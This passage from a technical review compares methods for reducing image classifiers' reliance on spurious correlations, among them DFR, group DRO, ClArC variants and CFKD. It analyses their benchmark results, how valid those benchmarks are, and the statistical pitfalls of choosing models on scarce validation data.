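Spread Spurious Attribute did better at every budget. When the budget fell from all the labels to 5% of them, its lead grew from 2.3 to 11.1 points on Waterbirds but shrank from 8.7 to 4.5 points on CelebA. With 10% of the labels on Waterbirds, its network for predicting the background trained on only 58 labelled images, six of them from the smallest group.

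This is good evidence that training on a few group labels can be more useful than only tuning with them. However, methods that use the same number of labels can still differ in other ways, such as computing time. Spread Spurious Attribute trains the network that predicts the cue several times, on different parts of the data, before it trains the final classifier. Plotting performance against computing time could therefore give a different picture from plotting it against the number of labels.

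#### Ranking by type of supervision

Many papers deal with unequal supervision by marking it in their tables. Kirichenko and colleagues show whether each method has group labels for the training and validation data. A double tick means the method trains on the validation set as well as tuning on it. Ghaznavi and colleagues also mark group information when they compare EVaLS with other methods. Readers can then compare methods within a category, such as those that use group labels only for tuning.

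Such rankings are useful to someone who has one kind of label and can't get another. They don't help someone decide whether more supervision is worth getting, because that requires comparing methods across categories. The categories are also coarse. A method gets the same tick for validation labels whether it needs five labelled images or 19,867. In a table that marks only group labels, CFKD would be in the category with the least supervision, even when its teacher has learned from balanced data.

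## Which methods work best when all get the same scarce data?

Delzer and Bender ran DFR, group DRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD on the same base models and small datasets. CFKD performed best most often, and DFR usually improved the classifier only a little. This result is weaker evidence against DFR than it looks, partly because Delzer and Bender changed how DFR fits the last layer.

### The nine tests

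Four of the five image datasets (Squares, smiling, hair colour and tissue) come in two artificial versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. The fifth, the follicle dataset, keeps its natural mix of groups and brings the total to nine tests.

In a version with two minority groups, the cue matches the class in 98% of the images of each class. In a version with one minority group, the cue is split evenly within one class (250 images each way) and 490 to 10 in the other. A rule that uses only the cue is right on 740 of 1,000 images instead of 980, so learning the core feature can reduce the base model's training error more. The base models had a higher average group accuracy (AGA) in the versions with one minority group.

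Each test has a single base model, a ResNet-18 trained from random weights by ERM for up to 300 epochs. Delzer and Bender kept the epoch with the highest ordinary validation accuracy, as a developer unaware of the cue would. They chose the corrected models by validation AGA, except for CFKD's, which they chose by feedback accuracy because CFKD has no group labels.

The test sets are much larger than the training sets. Squares has 1,600 test images, tissue 6,800 and smiling 19,400, all balanced across the groups. Hair colour has 20,260, with 165 in the rarest group. The follicle dataset has 1,507 images altogether, which leaves about 150 for testing.

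### Results with correct group labels

The table shows AGA on the test images. "Two" and "one" refer to the number of minority groups, and the best result in each row is in bold.

| Test | Base model | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | **94.5%** |
| Squares, one | 68.1% | 73.9% | 77.1% | 85.2% | **92.4%** | 91.5% |
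| Smiling, two | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | **79.6%** |
| Smiling, one | 59.4% | 58.2% | 64.0% | 65.6% | 80.5% | **86.6%** |
| Hair colour, two | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | **79.1%** |
| Hair colour, one | 76.2% | 76.9% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 78.6% | **87.2%** |
| Tissue, two | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | **81.3%** | 78.7% |
| Tissue, one | 75.4% | **81.8%** | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
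| Follicles, natural mix | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | **83.9%** |

CFKD has the highest AGA in six tests and the second highest in two. It fails only on the tissue dataset with one minority group, where its AGA is the same as the base model's and DFR has the highest. DFR also comes second on follicles, 1.2 points behind CFKD, but with about 150 test images, that gap could easily be due to chance.

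Delzer and Bender write that DFR beat group DRO in three tests, but their figures show four: smiling and hair colour with two minority groups, tissue with one minority group, and follicles. DFR led by 3.5 points on follicles and only slightly in the other three. Group DRO's advantage in the remaining five tests was larger on average.

Averaging the gains over the base model shows where the differences between methods come from:

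| Mean gain, in points | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGA, all nine tests | 4.2 | 6.6 | 10.6 | 14.3 | 19.4 |
| AGA, Squares and portraits (six tests) | 2.2 | 5.0 | 11.3 | 15.9 | 23.3 |
| AGA, tissue and follicles (three tests) | 8.2 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 11.6 |
| WGA, all nine tests | 13.6 | 26.1 | 25.7 | 38.3 | 41.2 |

On Squares and the portraits, CFKD gained about ten times as much as DFR. On the medical images, the five methods were within 3.4 points of each other, and a different method came first in each of the three tests. The ranking is least clear on these images, which matters because Delzer and Bender designed the study with medical diagnosis in mind.

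Worst-group accuracy (WGA) also gives a closer contest between CFKD and RR-ClArC. These five tests show how the two measures can differ:

| WGA | Base model | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% | **88.3%** |
| Smiling, two | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 32.6% | **51.2%** |
| Tissue, two | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 62.6% | **68.7%** | 45.9% |
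| Tissue, one | 42.1% | 60.5% | **75.6%** | 65.3% | 54.9% | 36.2% |
| Follicles, natural mix | 48.1% | **70.8%** | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

CFKD had the best worst-group accuracy in four of the nine tests, RR-ClArC in three, and group DRO and DFR in one each. On the tissue data with one minority group, CFKD left average group accuracy unchanged but lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 points.

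Even the best method, CFKD, often left the classifier performing poorly on one group. Worst-group accuracy after CFKD was 52% or lower in four of the nine tests, and guessing would give 50%. On smiling with two minority groups, for instance, CFKD's AGA of 79.6% is the highest in its row by 11 points, but the classifier is barely better than guessing on one group of faces.

Some gains also came with lower accuracy on the majority groups. After group DRO on Squares with two minority groups, the four group accuracies average 61.3% and the lowest is 50.3%. The two majority groups therefore average at most 72.3%, although the base model classified nearly all of their images correctly.

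A Squares image is defined mainly by two brightness values, one for the square and one for the background, so Delzer and Bender could plot every classifier's decision boundary. Ideally, the boundary depends only on the square's brightness. DFR barely moved the boundary in the version with two minority groups. Group DRO made it irregular. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC moved it towards the ideal without worsening results for the majority groups, and CFKD's boundary came close to the ideal in both versions.

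### Results with labels from heatmaps

Delzer and Bender repeated five of the tests with group labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps of the classifier's decisions. They couldn't get usable labels in the other four tests. The table shows AGA with correct labels, then with SpRAy's.

| Test | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two | 52.1% → 52.1% | 61.3% → 64.2% | 78.6% → 76.1% | 79.6% → 86.8% |
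| Squares, one | 73.9% → 68.8% | 77.1% → 76.8% | 85.2% → 76.2% | 92.4% → 90.4% |
| Smiling, two | 57.5% → 54.0% | 56.3% → 59.6% | 65.9% → 64.6% | 68.7% → 57.0% |
| Tissue, one | 81.8% → 77.5% | 81.0% → 77.0% | 81.5% → 76.5% | 75.1% → 75.8% |
| Follicles | 82.7% → 76.1% | 79.2% → 73.5% | 76.6% → 78.3% | 79.8% → 68.8% |

AGA fell in 14 of the 20 cases, by up to 11.7 points. On follicles, RR-ClArC scored below the base model's 72.5%. CFKD's scores stay the same because it uses no group labels, and it now leads in four of these five tests instead of three.

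The two Squares rows also help show how much results vary by chance. SpRAy got only 3 of 1,000 labels wrong in one version and 7 in the other, so these runs nearly repeat the runs with correct labels and should have given almost the same results. But RR-ClArC gained 7.2 points in one version and P-ClArC lost 9.0 in the other. WGA changed even more, rising from 53.6% to 75.2% for RR-ClArC and falling from 63.0% to 32.2% for P-ClArC. Delzer and Bender attribute this mostly to model selection, which relied on two validation images per minority group.

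If near-repeats can differ by 9 points, most gaps between neighbouring methods in a single test mean little. CFKD's lead over the runner-up exceeds 9 points only on Squares and smiling with two minority groups. Its first place in six of nine tests is better evidence than the size of its lead in any one of them. But the near-repeats don't show how much CFKD's own results vary, because CFKD had none.

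### Why did DFR do so little?

Delzer and Bender suggest three reasons for DFR's weak results: it had too few images, the base model had already fitted those images, and DFR changes only the last layer. Comparisons within the study can test each one.

#### Too few images

DFR refitted the last layer on eight images per group in every dataset except the follicle dataset, and so few images may not represent the group. The follicle dataset provided 93 images per group, and DFR improved most there, by 10.2 points.

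The hair colour results also fit this explanation. DFR, group DRO, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC all depended on the same few real minority portraits, and none gained more than 2.4 points. CFKD, which generated new portraits, gained 6.4 and 11.0 points.

But scarcity can't be the main reason DFR gained so little on Squares. In the version where DFR gained 1.0 point, P-ClArC gained 27.5 using the same training images to estimate the cue's direction. The few minority images evidently contained enough information for a large correction, at least with features this simple.

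#### Images the base model had already fitted

Seven of the nine base models classified every training image correctly, so DFR had little loss left to reduce. In these seven tests, DFR raised AGA by an average of 3.0 points. In the other two (smiling with two minority groups, and follicles), it raised AGA by 6.2 and 10.2 points.

The smiling test is the more informative of the two because it used 32 images, like the seven tests with perfect training accuracy. In the smiling test, DFR raised WGA from 7.3% to 34.1%, more than P-ClArC or RR-ClArC did.

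DFR gained 7.9 and 6.4 points on the two tissue datasets even though both base models had perfect training accuracy, so prior fitting doesn't fully explain the results. A model can classify an image correctly without being confident, so the loss may have been higher on the tissue images than on Squares. That would explain why DFR could still change those models.

#### Only the last layer

Delzer and Bender noticed that DFR worked better on the medical images than on simple ones like Squares. They suggest that simple features may be easiest to separate in early layers, so changing the last layer comes too late. On Squares, P-ClArC worked best when it removed the cue right after the first layer, which gives some support to this idea.

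CFKD's results are strong evidence against this explanation, because CFKD also trained only the last layer in this study. It used the same frozen features as DFR and reached 94.5% on Squares, compared with 52.1% for DFR. So there is a last layer that classifies Squares well, but DFR didn't find it. The same holds for smiling with one minority group, where CFKD reached 86.6% and DFR 58.2%.

This argument depends on the description in the 2026 study. The 2025 CFKD paper reports identical CFKD scores for five of the tests, but says only that the classifier is retrained.

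An experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues supports this. They sorted handwritten digits into five classes, gave each class its own colour in most of the training images, and trained a small network without pretraining. When the colour matched the class in 99.5% of images, the network's WGA was 0.0%. Refitting the last layer on held-out digits with random colours raised it to 80.4%. When the colour matched in 95% of images, refitting raised WGA from 40.8% to 91.6%. The 98% correlation in the 2026 study lies between these two levels, so DFR can work despite a strong correlation and no pretraining. However, the held-out set was a tenth of the MNIST digit collection, which is thousands of images rather than 32.

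#### A different version of DFR

The 2026 study's version of DFR may also be a cause. Delzer and Bender continued training the existing last layer, with a learning rate of 0.01 and no penalty. The original method instead fits a new last layer, with a penalty, to each of ten balanced subsets and averages the ten layers.

Each of these differences could matter with so little data. ResNet-18 passes 512 features to its last layer, so a linear layer can separate 32 images in many ways, including ways that use the cue. The old layer already separates most of these small sets, and without a penalty, little moves it towards a different solution. Averaging over ten subsets would also have used more of the data, since ten draws of eight images from a majority group of 392 cover about 73 different images on average.

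It is unclear how much the original recipe would have helped. It would probably have done better on Squares, where the frozen features allow a good last layer and the two brightness values are simple. On the portraits, eight images per group may be too few for any version. Ahsan and colleagues found that DFR made a skin-lesion classifier worse even with 25 images per group.

Running the original procedure on the same base models and the same 32 images would show how much of the shortfall comes from the changed procedure. A second run with new images from the same groups would show how much comes from reusing images the models have already seen. Both runs would take almost no time, since they only fit a last layer to 32 images.

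### Where does CFKD's lead come from?

In their 2025 paper on CFKD, Bender and colleagues had already compared it with the same four methods. They used 1,000 images and a correlation of 0.96, meaning the cue matched the class 98% of the time. The competing methods had perfect group labels, which Bender and colleagues say put CFKD at a disadvantage. But CFKD had a teacher trained on an extended dataset without the spurious correlation, so it is unclear whether it had less help than the other methods.

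The table sets the two studies' AGA results side by side. All datasets except follicles are the versions with two minority groups.

| Test | DFR, 2025 | DFR, 2026 | CFKD, both studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 52.1% | 52.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | 53.0% | 57.5% | 79.6% |
| Hair colour | 77.5% | 73.1% | 79.1% |
| Tissue | 71.9% | 63.2% | 78.7% |
| Follicles | 73.3% | 82.7% | 83.9% |

The scores for Group DRO and P-ClArC are also the same in both studies. The results therefore seem to come largely from the same runs, and the 2026 study does not independently confirm CFKD's lead.

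DFR's scores differ between the two studies by 4 to 9 points on four of the five datasets. Its average is almost the same (65.6% and 65.7%), but its rank changes. With the 2025 score, DFR would be second on hair colour, less than 2 points behind CFKD. The base model scored 65.9% on follicles in 2025 and 72.5% in 2026, so CFKD's gain there is either 18.0 or 11.4 points.

#### The generated images and the teacher

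One baseline in the 2025 paper added images from the same diffusion model CFKD uses, but without targeting the classifier's weaknesses. This raised AGA by 11.8 points on smiling and 3.8 on Squares, and left it unchanged on the other three datasets. More images alone therefore explain little of CFKD's gain.

The teacher's answers matter a great deal. Bender and colleagues tried different teachers on a version of Squares with a weaker correlation. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier to guessing. A human, a trained network and a program that checked which part of the image had changed all improved the classifier, and the network improved it most. This is some evidence that a person can replace the network, but seeing whether a small square has become brighter is much easier than judging an altered tissue image.

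CFKD's results also depend on the image generator. With the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, AGA on the tissue images rose from 55.3% to 78.7%. Of three other generators, one had no effect on those images and two made the classifier worse. On Squares, two of the three had no effect and the third reached 88.1%. The high scores are therefore for CFKD combined with the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, whose developers include Bender.

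CFKD also improved classifiers when the training data had no built-in spurious correlation. Bender and colleagues infer that the teacher passed on knowledge about other, unknown cues. Some of the gain may simply come from the extra labelled images rather than from correcting spurious features. RR-ClArC improved by a similar amount in this case after a long search for good settings, so the gain doesn't require a teacher.

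#### When DFR catches up

Bender and colleagues varied the number of images on two datasets, Squares and smiling. On both, DFR and RR-ClArC did badly with few images and improved faster than CFKD as the number grew, but they stayed behind it. This supports the view that DFR's problem is partly a shortage of data.

Pretrained features also narrowed the gap. The table shows AGA on the tissue images for a ResNet-18 trained from random weights and for UNI, a large network pretrained on tissue images.

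| Features | Base model | DFR | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 55.3% | 71.9% | 78.7% |
| UNI, fine-tuned | 67.9% | 68.3% | 70.6% |
| UNI, not fine-tuned | 70.6% | 73.6% | 75.2% |

CFKD's lead over DFR shrinks from 6.8 points with the ResNet-18 to 2.3 and 1.6 with the two versions of UNI. For classifiers built on pretrained networks, now the usual case, the difference is therefore likely to be smaller than the 2026 study suggests. Oddly, the ResNet-18 does better than both versions of UNI after CFKD, but after DFR it does worse than the version without fine-tuning.

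### How general are the results?

Delzer and Bender list several limits of their own study. Every test uses two classes of images, one intended spurious feature and one architecture. With more classes, CFKD would have to generate more altered images, while DFR would have to divide the same data into more groups, so it isn't obvious which method's performance would drop more.

Each test also uses one base model. A network trained from another random start could learn the core feature better or worse, which would affect all five methods. The tables do not show how much the results vary across repeated runs, and the near-repeats on Squares suggest that the variation would be large. Delzer and Bender advise reading the results as practical trends, not absolute rankings.

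Bender also led the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD, and the 2026 study's two authors both worked on the 2025 paper. This doesn't make the scores wrong, and they openly report CFKD's failure on tissue. But they chose a setting with very few minority images, reasoning that DFR and group DRO had already been shown to work with hundreds of them. That setting is legitimate to study, but it is also where a method that generates minority images can help most.

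The newest test, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026), comes from the same group. They replace the slow generator with one that edits an image's features directly and, they report, runs up to 2,000 times faster. The teacher can then make one decision per kind of change instead of one per image. The researchers report that CFKD with the new generator's images beat correction methods that use group labels.

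They also point out that the older generator can isolate a feature only if it occupies its own part of the image. A colour cast covers the whole image, so this limit may partly explain why CFKD failed on tissue with one minority group. It can't be the full explanation, because CFKD gained 23 points on the other tissue version, which has the same cue.

No clearly independent test of CFKD seems to have appeared yet. Other researchers have published large comparisons of correction methods, and some found that ordinary ERM did as well as the specialized methods. Delzer and Bender know of no such comparison that includes CFKD or RR-ClArC, the two methods that did best in their study.

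## How far can benchmark rankings be trusted?

Tuning ERM carefully can remove most of another method's lead over it. Two papers got much stronger ERM results than earlier ones had: *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy*, by Idrissi and colleagues, and *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, by Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023). The table shows how the lead of Just Train Twice (JTT) changed, measured in worst-group accuracy (WGA).

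| Source of the figures | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, JTT | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT's developers | 72.6% | 86.7% | 47.2% | 81.1% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 85.6% | 79.7% | 75.6% |
| Joshi and colleagues | 80.1% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 81.5% |

On CelebA, JTT leads the baseline by 34 points in the first row, trails it by 4 in the second and leads it by 3 in the third. JTT's own scores differ by at most 6 points across these rows, so most of the change in the gap comes from the baseline.

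These stronger baselines still benefited from group labels. Joshi and colleagues chose ERM's settings by worst-group accuracy on a group-labelled validation set. Their ERM model's average accuracy on CelebA was only 83.4%, compared with 95.3% for Kirichenko and colleagues' model. The tuning probably favoured settings that reduced accuracy on the majority groups.

Simple balancing also did well against group DRO. Training on balanced subsets, as Idrissi and colleagues did, scored 2 points higher than group DRO on Waterbirds and about 1 point lower on CelebA. Joshi and colleagues drew the same number of examples from each group for every training batch. In their results, this scored 2 to 4 points higher than group DRO on four datasets and 0.8 points lower on CelebA, although they write that it beat group DRO on all five.

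### Selecting a model by its worst class

The largest of these comparisons is SubpopBench, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Change is Hard*. They trained over 10,000 models to test 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, and found that existing algorithms improve accuracy on rare groups only when training and test data differ in certain ways.

SubpopBench divides subpopulation shift into four kinds: spurious correlations, rare attributes, rare classes, and attributes that never occur in training. Only four of its 12 datasets contain a spurious correlation by this classification: Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift (images of cats and dogs), and a set of chest X-rays from several hospitals. MultiNLI and CivilComments, two of the four standard benchmarks, are not among them. A good average score on SubpopBench is therefore only weak evidence that a method corrects spurious correlations.

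Successful algorithms relied on group labels for model selection, but Yang and colleagues found that choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst *class* worked surprisingly well. This method requires only class labels.

Whether worst-class accuracy selects the better classifier probably depends on the validation set. The made-up bird classifier from the start of this reference gets 95% of waterbirds right on water and 55% on land. If the validation set has the training mix of backgrounds, the classifier's worst class is waterbirds, at 93.0%. The background-only rule scores 95.0% on both classes, so it would be selected even though its worst-group accuracy is zero. If each class is split evenly between the backgrounds, as in the actual Waterbirds validation set, worst-class accuracy is 75% for the classifier and 50% for the rule, so the classifier would be selected.

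On CelebA the criterion can work even with a skewed validation set, because much of the problem there is that ERM predicts "blond" too rarely. But predicting a rare class more often can lower precision, the share of those predictions that are correct. Suppose 150 of 1,000 people are blond. One classifier recognizes 120 of them and calls 20 dark-haired people blond, while another recognizes 140 and calls 85 dark-haired people blond. The second has a worst-class accuracy of 90% instead of 80%, but its precision for "blond" is only 62%, compared with 86% for the first. Yang and colleagues found this kind of trade-off between WGA and precision in their results and argue that WGA should not be the only measure.

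### Do the benchmarks agree with each other?

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) used scores published by Yang and colleagues to compare each pair of datasets. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA, and negatively correlated with scores on NICO++ (photographs of objects in settings such as grass or water). DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

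Part of the explanation may be that NICO++ tests something other than reliance on spurious correlations. Yang and colleagues do not count it among the datasets with a spurious correlation, and some of its groups have no training images.

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

- ERM must fail on it, meaning that an ERM classifier's accuracy varies between groups.
- It must discriminate between methods, meaning that their WGAs differ.
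- It must agree most with the benchmarks that resemble it and less with the others, which they call convergent validity.

The third requirement needs a measure of resemblance. Bell and colleagues use the difficulty that the spurious correlation adds to the task,

$$K=\log\frac{P(Y\mid X,\,M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y\mid X,\,M_{\text{ERM}})} .$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the test inputs and labels of the worst group, $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is an ordinary ERM model, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same network trained with each example weighted in inverse proportion to its group's size. If $M_{\text{RW}}$ assigns an image's true label a probability of 0.6 and $M_{\text{ERM}}$ assigns it 0.2, that image contributes $\ln 3\approx 1.1$. A value near zero means that discouraging use of the cue makes little difference to the worst group.

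In tests on altered versions of Waterbirds, $K$ rose with the strength of the correlation and with noise added to the bird, and it fell with noise added to the background. A simpler measure, the mutual information between cue and label, stayed the same at every level of background noise.

The table gives the results for nine benchmarks. The two middle columns are standard deviations in percentage points, the first over groups and the second over methods. Convergent validity is the rate at which agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in $K$ grows, so higher is better.

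| Benchmark | $K$ | ERM failure | Discrimination | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
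| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG, a set of ImageNet pictures in nine classes, meets none of the requirements. It has no background labels, which helps explain why it shows no clear worst group. MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants meet the first two requirements but not the third. Bell and colleagues built Animals vs. Plants as a check. Its cue is the continent where a picture was taken, which networks can hardly detect.

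The verdict on MultiNLI is less certain than it appears in the table. $K$ depends on the network, and Bell and colleagues say that values from an image network and a language model are not comparable. Yet MultiNLI's convergent validity comes from comparing it with all the other benchmarks, most of which contain images. Its slightly negative $K$ is better evidence, because both models in that calculation are language models. This negative value fits Yang and colleagues' classification and Holstege and colleagues' suggestion that negation words may be needed for the task.

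The score for Waterbirds may be too high. The comparison includes Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, made with the same program and group sizes, and two benchmarks this similar are almost certain to agree.

The best method differs even between Waterbirds and Citybirds. In Bell and colleagues' own runs, a robust training method called LISA was best on Waterbirds, and weighting examples by group size was best on Citybirds. DFR, which ranked first on Waterbirds in the published scores, was best only on CelebA in those runs. Bell and colleagues followed Yang and colleagues' procedure, so the top-ranked method can change when someone repeats the experiment.

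### Can a benchmark tell you which method to use?

Bell and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a method for a new dataset. The first is to use the method with the best average over all benchmarks, which was group DRO. The second is to average over only the valid benchmarks, which favours resampling the groups to equal size. The third is to calculate $K$ for the new dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest $K$, and use the method that performed best on it.

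They tested this by treating each dataset in turn as the new one. They also included Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world. The table shows the WGA each choice would have given.

| New dataset | Best on all | Best on valid | Best on closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| CheXpert | 71.8% | 74.2% | 74.0% |
| Citybirds | 89.5% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
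| Coloured digits | 70.8% | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| MetaShift | 75.9% | 80.0% | 72.3% |
| NICO++ | 33.3% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| Waterbirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| Dollar Street | 58.7% | 58.8% | 59.3% |

Bell and colleagues recommend averaging only over valid benchmarks, and say that choosing by the closest one may improve on that. Choosing by the closest benchmark gave a better result in five of the eight cases, but it was 7.7 points worse on MetaShift and half a point worse on average. Most of the other differences are under 2 points, so the choice between these three strategies matters less than avoiding methods that do well on only a few benchmarks.

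Four methods (resampling, reweighting, group DRO and CRT) had a high typical WGA and varied little between benchmarks. CRT is an older form of last-layer retraining, designed for rare classes. Apart from the ranking, calculating $K$ can help in deciding whether to use methods against spurious correlations. Dollar Street has a low $K$, so these methods may be the wrong remedy for a network that does badly on photographs from poorer regions.

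### What changes with more groups and classes

Waterbirds and CelebA each have two classes and four groups. Joshi and colleagues added three datasets with more groups: UrbanCars (two classes, eight groups), SpuCoAnimals (four classes, eight groups) and SpuCoSun (four classes, 16 groups). In SpuCoSun, the task is to name the kind of place in a picture, and the spurious cue is an object that an image generator added. The table shows WGA for ERM and five of the eight methods they tested.

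| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | SpuCoAnimals | SpuCoSun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.1% | 78.7% | 56.8% | 39.0% | 29.3% |
| SPARE | 91.6% | 86.5% | 80.5% | 61.6% | 62.2% |
| DFR | 90.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 66.5% | 67.3% |
| Group balancing | 88.1% | 88.6% | 82.7% | 69.9% | 69.9% |
| Group DRO | 85.7% | 89.4% | 78.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| PDE | 90.3% | 91.0% | 84.3% | 70.1% | 67.6% |

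PDE starts training on a small balanced set and gradually adds the rest of the data. SPARE needs no group labels on the training data, because it infers the groups by clustering a network's outputs early in training. It ranks first on Waterbirds but well below the methods with group labels on the last two datasets, so its Waterbirds result alone would be misleading. DFR is more consistent, ranking between second and fourth of the eight methods on every dataset. Group balancing has the same WGA and average accuracy (79.1%) on both SpuCo datasets, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

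Inferring groups is harder when the network takes longer to learn the cue. Joshi and colleagues made a second version of SpuCoSun in which the added object varies less (for instance, it is always a golf ball instead of one of three kinds of ball). ERM's WGA was lower on this version, at 21.9%, but JTT's rose from 55.8% to 63.5%. A network that learns the cue quickly makes mistakes that clearly identify the minority groups, so benchmarks with easy cues favour methods that depend on those mistakes.

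The gap between average accuracy and worst-group accuracy grew with the number of groups. For PDE it was at most 2.1 points with four groups, about 8 with eight and 10.1 with 16. Joshi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of finding settings that suit every group. They note that a controlled experiment isn't possible, because changing the number of groups changes the task.

Chance produces part of this gap. SpuCoSun has about 250 test images per group, so an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of 2.7 points. If a classifier were equally good on all 16 groups, its lowest measured group accuracy would still be about 5 points below the mean. WGAs are therefore not comparable between datasets with different numbers of groups.

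#### The cost of finding good settings

All the methods were very sensitive to their settings. On every dataset, the worst combination of settings within the recommended ranges reached at most 30% of the worst-group accuracy (WGA) of the best one. Choosing settings carefully raised scores on UrbanCars by an average of 23%, and by up to 37%, over those in the 2023 paper that introduced the dataset. These gains are larger than most differences between methods.

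For each method, Joshi and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings and repeated the best three with three random seeds. They report that choosing settings takes about 100 times as much computing time for methods that infer groups, because each way of inferring the groups requires training a new classifier to measure its WGA. They suggest checking the inferred groups against the group labels on the validation set instead, since the accuracy of the groups correlated strongly with the final WGA. This saves computing time but still requires group labels.

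### What if the groups are the wrong ones?

A ranking by WGA assumes that the groups capture the cause of the problem. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example where they did not. A chest X-ray classifier was more accurate for one sex than for the other, and balancing the data by sex didn't help. Later work found that the classifier relied on chest drains and ECG wires, which were unevenly distributed between men and women. When the test images were balanced for these objects, accuracy was the same for both sexes.

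Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets, where a cue $A$ matches the label $Y$ in 95% of examples from one subgroup and 80% from another. The attribute $S$ that separates the subgroups, such as sex, is otherwise irrelevant. They trained with group DRO and with resampling, using different definitions of the groups, and tested on data in which all combinations were equally common. The table shows accuracy on the worse of the two $S$ subgroups, averaged over both methods.

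| Groups used in training | Worst accuracy | Gap between subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| $S$ | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Random | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| $A$ and $Y$ | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| $A$, $Y$ and $S$ | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Random groups worked at least as well as the subgroups that showed the disparity. Reducing the gap between men and women requires balancing the drains. Across the experiments, the choice of groups changed overall AUC by between −0.08 and more than +0.07. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

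Their explanation is that reweighting helps only if it can bring the training data closer to the unbiased mix. There are eight combinations of $A$, $Y$ and $S$, each with a share of 1/8 in the unbiased data. If $p_k$ is the share of combination $k$ after reweighting, the distance is

$$D=\sum_{k=1}^{8}\frac18\,\ln\frac{1/8}{p_k} .$$

The original training data have a distance of $D=0.527$. Balancing $S$ leaves this unchanged because its two subgroups are already the same size. Balancing the four combinations of $A$ and $Y$ lowers it to 0.113, and balancing all eight combinations of $S$, $A$ and $Y$ lowers it to zero. The smallest distance a grouping could reach had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.97 with performance on the unbiased data, depending on the dataset and method.

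Splitting the groups more finely made no significant difference. Wrong labels did limited harm, since group DRO and resampling still beat ERM when more than 10% of the labels for $A$ and $Y$ were wrong. A missing cue is therefore a more serious problem than a few mislabelled examples. Similarly, Ghaznavi and colleagues found that DFR did badly when its group labels described only one of two cues. The experiments cover only spurious correlations that the researchers had built in, so they knew the right groups in advance.

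### Choosing a model with two validation images

In most of Delzer and Bender's tests, each minority group had two validation images. When there were two minority groups, each majority group had 98. One more correctly classified minority image then raises average group accuracy (AGA) by 50/4 = 12.5 points, 49 times as much as one more majority image (about 0.26 points).

Suppose a corrected classifier has a true accuracy of 40% on a minority group. It gets both validation images right with a probability of $0.4^2=16\%$. If someone tries 20 such classifiers and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets both right is

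$$1-0.84^{20}\approx 97\% .$$

That classifier appears to have perfect accuracy on the group, while a good classifier with a true accuracy of 80% gets at least one of the two images wrong 36% of the time.

With two minority groups, a classifier with 40% accuracy has a 2.6% chance of getting all four images right. Among 20 such classifiers, the chance that at least one does so is 40%. The search for P-ClArC covered at least 156 combinations, counting the three ways of pooling the activations, and with 156 classifiers the chance is 98%. These figures treat the results as independent, but all the classifiers start from the same base model and are scored on the same images. This makes lucky results less frequent, but if the images are easy, every classifier gets them right and the validation score can't distinguish between the classifiers.

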